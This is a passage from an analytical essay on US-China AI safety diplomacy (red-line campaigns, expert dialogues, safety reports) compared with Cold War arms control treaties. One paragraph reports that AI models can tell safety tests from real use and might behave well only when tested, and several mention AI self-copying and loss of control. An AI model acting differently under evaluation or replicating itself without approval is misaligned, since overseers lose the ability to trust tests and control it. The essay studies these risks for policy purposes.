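Leaving the list open presumably made it easier to collect signatures, since a human rights lawyer and a computer scientist could each have a different line in mind. But this reverses Sunstein's advice, because the signatories agreed on the abstract idea that there should be red lines and left the particulars to governments, whose interests are further apart than theirs. China would be very unlikely to accept a ban on mass surveillance, and the major military powers have resisted a ban on autonomous weapons. Bans on AI copying itself or making nuclear launch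 decisions are more promising, because neither government has said it wants AI to do these things unsupervised.

By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not reached the agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi finished their September summit in Washington without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced a plan for a line to report AI incidents. The campaign did keep the subject in front of officials. The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* describes a meeting on red lines and incident response whose speakers included a UN under-secretary-general, an Indian ambassador and an adviser at the European Commission.

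Fifteen months was a short time to reach a binding agreement with enforcement, so the missed deadline is weak evidence about whether governments could ever agree. It is fairer to criticise the campaign for not giving governments a specific proposal to accept or reject. If it had asked only for a ban on unauthorised self-copying, a government that refused would have had to explain why.

### Agreeing on the evidence first

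Other scientists have tried to give governments shared reasons before asking for shared rules. The largest effort is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit and which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, reports that more than 100 experts worked on it and that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The experts had full control of the content, so governments could advise on it but not veto it.

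AI models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable, according to a summary by Fattahi (2026). This bears directly on the red line against deception, because a model could behave well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. The scientists could agree on this because researchers can observe it in existing systems.

Experts who had read the same studies disagreed about how likely loss of control is. The January 2025 edition recorded that some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. More evidence may narrow the disagreement, but a government that waits for experts to agree before accepting a limit could wait a very long time.

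The Singapore Consensus is less ambitious. In April 2025 more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to choose priorities for technical safety research. Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "vigorous global debate" about how to keep AI safe and says researchers should at least identify the work most of them consider valuable. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI safety institute among the participants.

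A research agenda is a kind of incompletely theorized agreement. Someone who expects AI to escape human control and someone who only wants reliable software can both fund better tests. Governments give up little by agreeing to one, however, because nobody has to stop doing anything.

The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to IISD, the panel warned in its first report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI. Because the panel is part of the UN system, countries outside the AI summits have a reason to treat its findings as partly their own.

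The campaigners and the report writers overlap, since Bengio belongs to both groups, and their methods suit different stages of an agreement. Countries can start a ban on self-copying without agreeing on a forecast. But Finke's problem returns when they want to relax or tighten a limit, because they then have to judge how large the danger is. A scientific body that both sides already trust would help with that judgment, so the International AI Safety Report might be most useful after a rule exists.

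### What Pugwash achieved

Noema compares the AI dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, at which Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The first conference was held in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists to meet. The conferences and one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

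Ideas from Pugwash did reach heads of government. At a conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, so that a treaty would need fewer foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and did not use the stations.

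Pugwash scientists also argued about missile defence. American participants told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Most of the Soviets found this perverse, since defending one's people seemed plainly right. Prime Minister Kosygin was still making that argument to the Americans in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences.

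In a 1992 article on how the idea of arms control spread, the political scientist Emanuel Adler credited American strategists and scientists with working out the theory behind the treaty. In his account, they first persuaded their own government, and the idea then reached Moscow through Pugwash and other contacts. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more weight to Soviet scientists, but finds that they mattered mainly when they could reach the top leadership.

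Sceptics doubt that the talks changed any minds in Moscow. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, so Soviet leaders had enough reason to limit it without being persuaded by American physicists. Soviet delegates also travelled with the state's permission, so historians find it hard to tell whether a delegate who softened had been persuaded or the government was testing a new position. The same uncertainty applies to Chinese participants today.

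If Adler is right about the order of events, the AI dialogues have a weakness on the American side. The arms control theorists advised presidents and moved in and out of government. But none of the signatories IDAIS lists was a serving American official, and the Trump administration's reasons differ greatly from the signatories'.

### How far the scientists resemble their governments

Scientists who choose to spend several days discussing extreme risks probably worry about them more than their colleagues do, and much more than their governments do. The circle is also small. Six people signed all four IDAIS statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers.

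Members of such a group may find it easier to agree with each other than with people at home. Xiao says many experts on both sides share similar concerns "regardless of political differences". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has supplied more co-authors for American papers on AI safety than any other country. The two governments had cooperated far less. Some of the paper's authors help run IDAIS, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

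The UN's consultations before its July 2026 dialogue allow a more direct comparison between governments and other groups. Brookings reports that the consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put help building AI skills and infrastructure first. Most other groups put safety first. The ranking combines all governments, and many poorer countries want AI more than they fear it, so the gap between governments and other groups may be smaller in the US and China.

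Which experts take part affects what they agree on. The Beijing statement predicts that AI will approach or surpass human intelligence, but in the Brookings dialogue the Chinese team was more doubtful than the American team about when, or whether, such systems would arrive. Dong thought the gap was real and attributed it partly to a Chinese view of intelligence as something built up endlessly through experience, and partly to Chinese companies' interest in practical products. She was speaking in January 2025, and progress since then may have changed some minds.

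The Brookings dialogue is better evidence than IDAIS that people can agree on AI safety rules without agreeing on why. The dialogue's members disagreed about where AI was heading but still agreed that humans should make the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Selection matters less for finding ideas than for measuring support. A small group of like-minded people may write a good rule, but their signatures are poor evidence that governments would follow it. Chinese signatures may be slightly better evidence than American ones, because two of the Shanghai signatories work at the CAICT, the state-linked testing institute, and would be unlikely to sign a text they expected their government to reject outright.

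### Effects on government policy

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have the best claim to have influenced a government. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden who led the American team, said in the webinar that this principle was one of the points the dialogue had agreed on before the two presidents endorsed it. Forrest gave much of the credit to the glossary.

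Kahl and Forrest were praising a project that one of them led and the other paid for. Official diplomacy could also have produced the statement. A year before Lima, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that the American government was pressing for rules on military AI, and that China seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command. The dialogue was four years old by then and could have contributed to that progress. It seems reasonable to conclude that the dialogue made the statement easier to reach, but not that Xi would have refused without it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also points out that the statement was not a formal agreement.

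The most suggestive evidence that IDAIS influenced governments is a similarity in wording. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists opposed AI that copies itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries named self-copying "without explicit human approval or permission" as a possible severe risk. Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, who later signed the Shanghai statement, argued for international red lines at the Seoul summit. The drafters may well have read the Beijing text. But American evaluators had been testing models since 2023 for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term the ministers used, so the idea could have reached the drafters another way. China, whose officials had heard the scientists' proposal in person, did not sign the Seoul statement.

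Track-two talks continued when official ones stopped. The American and Chinese governments held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, which Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, called "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different agendas. They had still not held another by September 2026, more than two years later, as Xiao complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). In April 2026 American experts spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing asking whether China shared their concern about losing control of AI, and concluded in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that it did. At a summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks, though the experts themselves said that AI was already on the summit's agenda and that the administration was already monitoring runaway systems.

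The notification system that the two governments discussed in September also resembles the experts' advice. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe it as a way to report AI incidents that threaten national security, and in June Xiao had recommended better communication about major incidents. Officials may have taken the idea from the experts, but they already had a precedent in the first hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963.

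## Arms control rules that held although reasons differed

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and on rules about Antarctica, nuclear tests, warships and the spread of nuclear weapons. Those rules lasted for decades, although the governments that accepted them often wanted different things. Historians can read many of the American papers from these negotiations and some of the Soviet ones, so those governments' reasons are better documented than the reasons of governments now discussing AI.

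### Antarctica

In the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica. The British claim covered the whole Argentine sector and most of the Chilean one (Hayton, *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, 1960). The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but might still have made their own.

Twelve countries with scientists in the Antarctic signed a treaty in December 1959. Its central rule, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), is that "Antarctica shall be used for peaceful purposes only". Article I makes this principle specific by prohibiting military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may still help with research and other peaceful work. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

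The American government had started with a very different plan. A draft policy from May 1957, printed in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957), aimed to keep Antarctica under the control of the United States and its friends and "exclude our most probable enemies". It also sought freedom for science and access to any useful resources, and proposed announcing an American claim by January 1959.

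Soviet scientists had already built stations in Antarctica and seemed likely to stay. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still opposed including the Soviet Union in any joint administration, according to minutes in a collection kept by the human rights group ICAAD. Eisenhower replied that if the Soviets set up a base, the United States could not remove them. That May he invited the Soviet Union and ten other countries to negotiate.

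The other parties had their own reasons. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* described science as a major Soviet interest, along with political, economic and military ones. The countries with territorial claims wanted to protect them. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, expected the most difficulty from Chile and Argentina, where people felt strongly about the British claim.

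Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty left existing territorial claims as they were. Signing the treaty neither weakens a country's claim nor obliges anyone to recognise it. Nothing a country does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its legal position, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A Chilean minister could therefore truthfully say at home that Chile had not given up its claim.

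Eleven of the twelve countries seemed ready to accept this article early on, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with the claims separately. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* credits Richard Casey, Australia's external affairs minister, with changing the Soviet position. In March 1959 Casey spoke privately to a Soviet deputy foreign minister at an economic conference in Queensland, mostly about reopening their countries' embassies, and followed up with a letter. The Soviet Union dropped its objection within weeks. Casey's arguments may not have been the only cause, since the two governments were also repairing their relations.

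The negotiators also had to decide how many exceptions to allow. Australia and Argentina proposed permitting non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. The Soviet delegation wanted to delete the exception, partly because it would complicate inspection, according to the American delegation head's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* (Phleger). The final text bans all nuclear explosions unless the parties later agree otherwise, so an inspector who finds signs of one doesn't have to work out what it was for.

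Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors from the active parties "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of Antarctica, including all stations and equipment. The parties must also announce their expeditions in advance. They settle doubtful cases mainly by talking at regular meetings, where every active party must approve any measure. The United States and Britain wanted compulsory legal settlement of disputes, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused, so going to court remains voluntary.

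The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961. By 2023 it had 56 parties, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), and none has left. Argentina and Britain stayed in it when they went to war in 1982 over the Falkland Islands, which lie just outside the treaty area. For the first thirty years the original signatories could not legally withdraw, as Hayton points out, but that does not explain why they have stayed since 1991.

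A sceptic could object that there was little in Antarctica to fight over. The 1957 draft described its economic value as slight and its strategic importance as remote. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that the defence secretary complained that June about the cost of keeping any stations there. The objection is strong for the early years but weaker for the 1980s, when governments had become interested in Antarctic minerals. They negotiated rules for mining, abandoned them when Australia and France objected, and agreed in 1991 to ban mining.

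Article IV may be a useful model for AI treaties. China and the United States cannot agree about export controls on chips, but a treaty against AI systems that copy themselves could state that signing it concedes nothing about those controls.

### Nuclear tests above ground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 bans all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible, as quoted in FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it, and most other countries joined later.

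The public wanted a nuclear test ban mainly because of fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to all testing. In 1962 alone the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

In a broadcast in July 1963, Kennedy told Americans that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would reduce tension, protect people from fallout, help prevent more countries from getting the bomb, and restrain the arms race in a way that favoured American security. Khrushchev's reasons are harder to establish. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded both leaders to slow the arms race. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, which was working on its own bomb and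 denounced the treaty as a fraud.

All three governments said they wanted to ban underground tests as well, but they could not agree on inspections. An explosion in the open air scatters particles that another country can collect thousands of kilometres away. A small underground explosion mainly produces a tremor, and seismologists in 1963 could not always tell it from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States therefore insisted on inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying.

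According to the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency), Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year in December 1962. The Americans eventually came down to a minimum of seven. The two sides also disagreed about whether the country under inspection should have a veto and how many monitoring stations to build and where. By the following spring the talks had stalled, and 34 American senators called for a ban that left out underground tests. Britain and the United States had proposed much the same thing in August 1962. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators finished in ten days.

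According to the official account, the governments failed to reach a complete test ban because they could not agree on how to check it, not because they had different reasons for wanting one. However, weapons designers in both countries also wanted to keep testing, and the dispute over inspections may have suited them.

The treaty contains no procedure for verification or for settling disputes. Each side monitored the other with its own aircraft and instruments. Compliance was sometimes in doubt because underground explosions could leak. In January 1965 debris from a Soviet explosion reached Japan, and the United States asked for an explanation. The Soviet Union replied that the leak was too small to count as a breach. The dispute was harder to settle because the English text refers to "debris" being present abroad, while the Russian text refers to radioactive fallout landing there, which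 arguably requires more material. Neither government thought the dispute was worth ending the treaty over.

None of the three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty has tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or underwater since 1963, although each can leave on three months' notice. France and China never signed, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

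The original parties had to give up little. They moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more underground explosions after 1963 than it had conducted in total before then. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of weapons by making tests much more expensive. The preamble, reproduced in the NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963), names "general and complete disarmament" as the parties' principal aim, and the ban has remained in place even though there is no longer a serious prospect of achieving it.

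American officials allege that China carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*. Resuming them underground would end a long pause in testing without breaking the 1963 treaty.

### Warships and aircraft at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

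The rules FAS lists include steps to avoid collisions and a duty not to interfere with the other side's formations. The agreement is most specific about threatening behaviour. Ships "shall not simulate attacks by aiming guns" or other weapons at the other side's passing ships, launch objects towards them, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Commanders must use recognised signals when they manoeuvre close together, and pilots must take great care near the other side's ships.

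American and Soviet officers both wanted to avoid losing a ship or starting a war by accident. The Soviet navy was also growing into an ocean-going force and had reason to value an agreement that treated it as the American navy's equal. The Americans wanted to keep watching Soviet ships at close range, which the rules allow if the watching ship keeps a safe distance and does not get in the way. The two sides did not have to settle whose navy had the better right to be in the Mediterranean.

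In the negotiations, Soviet officers wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans resisted. The agreement instead requires ships and aircraft to stay far enough apart to avoid the risk of collision, and leaves captains to judge how far that is. It does not set rules for submerged submarines. A 1973 protocol extended some protection to civilian ships.

A naval officer can usually see a breach as it happens, and often photograph it. The two governments exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, and their officers meet every year to review them. They continued these reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed of the original negotiation, which took two sessions of nine days each, to the naval staffs, who conducted it as a practical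 matter and kept it out of politics.

The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union collapsed. Dangerous incidents became less common after 1972, but the rules did not stop commanders who wanted to send a message. In April 2016 Russian jets repeatedly flew very close to the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic.

The annual review is probably the easiest part to copy for AI. If two governments had a rule about AI systems that break into computers abroad, engineers from both sides could go through the year's suspected cases without first agreeing on why the rule mattered. They would find it harder than the navies do to tell who was responsible, since a naval officer usually knows which country's ship cut across the bow.

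### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, is an exchange of promises, whereas in the other three cases the parties accepted the same rule for their own reasons. Countries without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all the parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

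The United States and the Soviet Union wanted few other countries to have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. Many smaller countries wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build them, and developing countries hoped for help with nuclear energy. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* sorts scholars' explanations into five groups: national security, international pressure, global norms, treaty benefits, and domestic politics.

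The ban on acquiring weapons in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to a specific rule that the parties agree on, and IAEA inspectors check compliance by auditing nuclear material. The parties also agree on disarmament as a general principle, but with no date and no agreed measure of progress. Scheinman (2021) describes them as divided into rigid camps over what the disarmament promise requires. Some see slow progress as bad faith, while others see it as a result of relations between the major powers.

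The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's record of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is good but imperfect. About 190 countries have joined, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons. Iraq ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya gave one up in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal that year and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country to have withdrawn, and no country has built a weapon while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* However, North Korea had produced plutonium while still a party.

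The parties hold a review conference about every five years. The one that ended on 22 May 2026 produced no agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important obstacle was a draft sentence declaring that Iran can "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA inspection.

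The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The president of the 11th conference, Do Hung Viet, called its failure "disastrous for this regime", but Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy (RIA Novosti, *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО*, 2026). Goodman thinks such conferences should not focus on regional disputes (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026).

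Three review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have failed to agree on a final document since 2010, so the parties have had no agreed statement since then of how well any of them is meeting its commitments. Countries that joined in the hope of disarmament have reason to feel cheated. But the treaty's legal duties do not depend on these documents, and delegates from all sides still expressed support for it.

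### Measuring the treaty's effect

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether most members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway because they never wanted them. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

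That is a large difference, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes the study as the most credible statistical answer so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant link.

The difficulty is that countries choose whether to join. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the treaty has no effect at all. Keen countries have a 10 percent chance of pursuing weapons in a given year and the rest have a 1 percent chance. If 60 percent of non-members are keen but only 2 percent of members are, the averages are

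non-members: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 1 = 6.4 percent

members: 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 ≈ 1.2 percent.

These figures are close to the study's, although the treaty in the example has no effect. Matching is meant to remove this bias by comparing countries that want a bomb equally. But a government that wants one has strong reasons to hide it, so researchers cannot match on this desire directly. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and the dates of their programmes are uncertain, so reclassifying a few cases can change the results. However, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

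Another study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, found that the non-proliferation regime discourages countries from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. If so, a limit on AI might be more useful before companies build the forbidden system than after.

CSIS also describes a case that bears on Rawls's worry about lapsing reasons. After one government joins, a later one may want the bomb and regret that its country joined, so the original reason for membership is gone. The new leaders may stay in anyway, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans and invite sanctions or an attack. Nobody knows how many members have been in this position, since those governments would not admit it.

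### Why the rules lasted

The table compares the four agreements on the features that might explain why they lasted.

| Agreement | How specific the rule is | How a breach comes to light | Cost of keeping it | Forum for disputes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Bans named activities | Inspectors can go anywhere | Low at first, higher once minerals mattered | Regular meetings | No withdrawals |
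| Partial Test Ban | Bans explosions in three environments | Debris and instruments abroad | Low, as tests moved underground | None | No open-air tests by the original parties |
| Incidents at Sea | Bans named manoeuvres | The other crew sees it | Low | Annual naval review | Fewer incidents, but some deliberate ones |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Specific on acquiring weapons, vague on disarmament | Inspections, sometimes too late | Low for most, high for a country that wants the bomb | Review conferences, often deadlocked | One withdrawal, several secret programmes |

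These four cases cannot show which feature made the agreements last. The rules were mostly specific, breaches were mostly visible, and complying mostly required little sacrifice, so any of the three could explain it. The cases were also chosen because the agreements lasted. A fair test would include agreements that had the same features but collapsed.

The mixture of reasons cannot explain their success either. The historian John Maurer finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that policymakers have usually pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals at the same time. If mixed reasons are that common, governments also had them for the agreements that failed. The four cases show only that rivals can keep a specific rule for decades without agreeing on why.

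An arms control rule can last without a standing forum, as the test ban has, though a forum may help where the rule requires judgement, such as when a captain must decide what distance is safe. A rule also does not need exact numbers, since the navies never agreed on any.

The best evidence for specific wording comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Most have kept the first, more precise promise, but they still argue about what the second one means. The promises differ in more than wording, though. Inspectors can check for diverted plutonium more easily than for good faith, and disarmament would require the nuclear powers to give up weapons they already have.

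In 1963, governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect from abroad and left out the ones they could not, so detectability clearly influenced what they were willing to sign. Its effect on whether they later complied is less clear, because they had little left to gain from testing in the open air. AI systems leave no fallout, and whether anyone could detect a forbidden one is a separate technical question.

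Supporters of AI limits should worry most about the possibility that these agreements may have held because they asked governments to give up little. Of the four, only the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks some governments to give up a weapon they badly want, and it is also the one whose members have run secret programmes. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission might require as little sacrifice as the ban on aiming guns at passing ships. A cap on the size of training runs would require far more from the United States and China, and the history of Antarctica and the test ban gives no reason to think they would keep it as easily.

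## Arms control rules that were broken or abandoned

In the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control treaties that failed, at least in part. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons from the start, and the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences thirty years later. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is a useful comparison because its members joined for largely the same humanitarian reason, yet five of them have now left.

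### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. The Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use these weapons first and went on developing them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. The United States started its own programme during the Second World War.

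Richard Nixon announced the end of the American biological warfare programme on 25 November 1969. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) contains the declassified papers, which show several reasons for the decision. The Vietnam War had made the programme unpopular, and the defence secretary wanted a review before the criticism grew. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little military use. Nixon also wanted credit as a peacemaker, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have done the same.

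Nuclear weapons made it easier for Nixon to give up biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Meselson added that a nuclear power had no interest in showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. When he announced the decision, Nixon (1969) assured Americans that keeping only a research programme would not leave them open to surprise.

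The United States decided to give up its biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Britain had proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971 (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The two superpowers then agreed on the wording, and the convention took effect in 1975.

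Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It does not ban dangerous microbes outright because doctors and vaccine makers need them. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and with small amounts the two activities can look identical. Nixon's secret directive of 1969 had already drawn a similar line, allowing offensive work where developing defences required it. The convention also had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

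#### The Soviet programme

At the time of the signing, the Soviet Union was beginning to expand its own programme massively, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found their explanation plausible in the 1980s, then led the team that disproved it after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

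Historians disagree about why Soviet leaders did this. One explanation is that they thought the Americans were cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, found that American intelligence had spread false stories about a secret American effort after 1969. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their view that these stories led Soviet officials to make more anthrax. Wampler points out that Soviet officials also had real grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee heard that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins despite Nixon's order. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, recalled believing in an American programme until he visited the supposed sites in December 1991.

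But the Soviet Union had worked on these weapons since the 1920s, well before the Americans began, and the news about the CIA came too late to explain an expansion already under way. Other accounts stress ambition at home. Soviet biologists, led by Yuri Ovchinnikov, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and the money also helped them rebuild a science that Stalin had nearly destroyed. The Russian military has kept its archives on the programme closed. The false belief probably made the programme larger, but it doesn't explain why it existed.

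The two governments certainly had different reasons for signing. The Americans thought the weapons were of little use to them, and the Soviet leaders evidently thought otherwise. That difference would have done no harm if the Soviet leaders had had another reason to comply, such as fear that inspectors would catch them.

#### The failed protocol

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections, and by early 2001 they had a draft protocol. The George W. Bush administration rejected it that July. According to Wampler, the administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and wanted to protect American defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

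Weeks later, New York Times reporters revealed some of that defensive research. American agencies had secretly built copies of a Soviet germ bomb to see how well it worked, and had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. The administration considered the projects lawful because their purpose was defensive. Foreign governments had only the administration's word for that purpose, and the Americans had once been in the same position with Moscow.

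The administration's doubts about verification were reasonable, since an inspector who finds a fermenter cannot tell how its owner plans to use it. Still, regular visits would have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to hide. A ban on AI models that help design pathogens would also be hard to verify if it exempted defensive research, because inspectors would again have to judge intent.

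### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one area.

Like the American scientists at Pugwash, many of the treaty's American supporters believed that missile defences would speed up the arms race. More practically, Nixon wanted to trade the American missile defence system for limits on Soviet missiles while it still had bargaining value, because it had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. Soviet leaders feared that American technology would pull ahead of theirs, and they wanted recognition as equals.

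Scholars disagree about whether Soviet leaders also accepted the Americans' theory. The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that they planned to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation who later wrote a history of the period, thought they had accepted that neither side could win. If Pipes was right, the treaty was a very clear case of an incompletely theorized agreement, and it still lasted three decades.

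It also survived a serious breach. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help direct a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said for years that it was for tracking satellites. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

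#### The "broad" reading

In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence that might include lasers in space. Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defences. But in October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed such tests.

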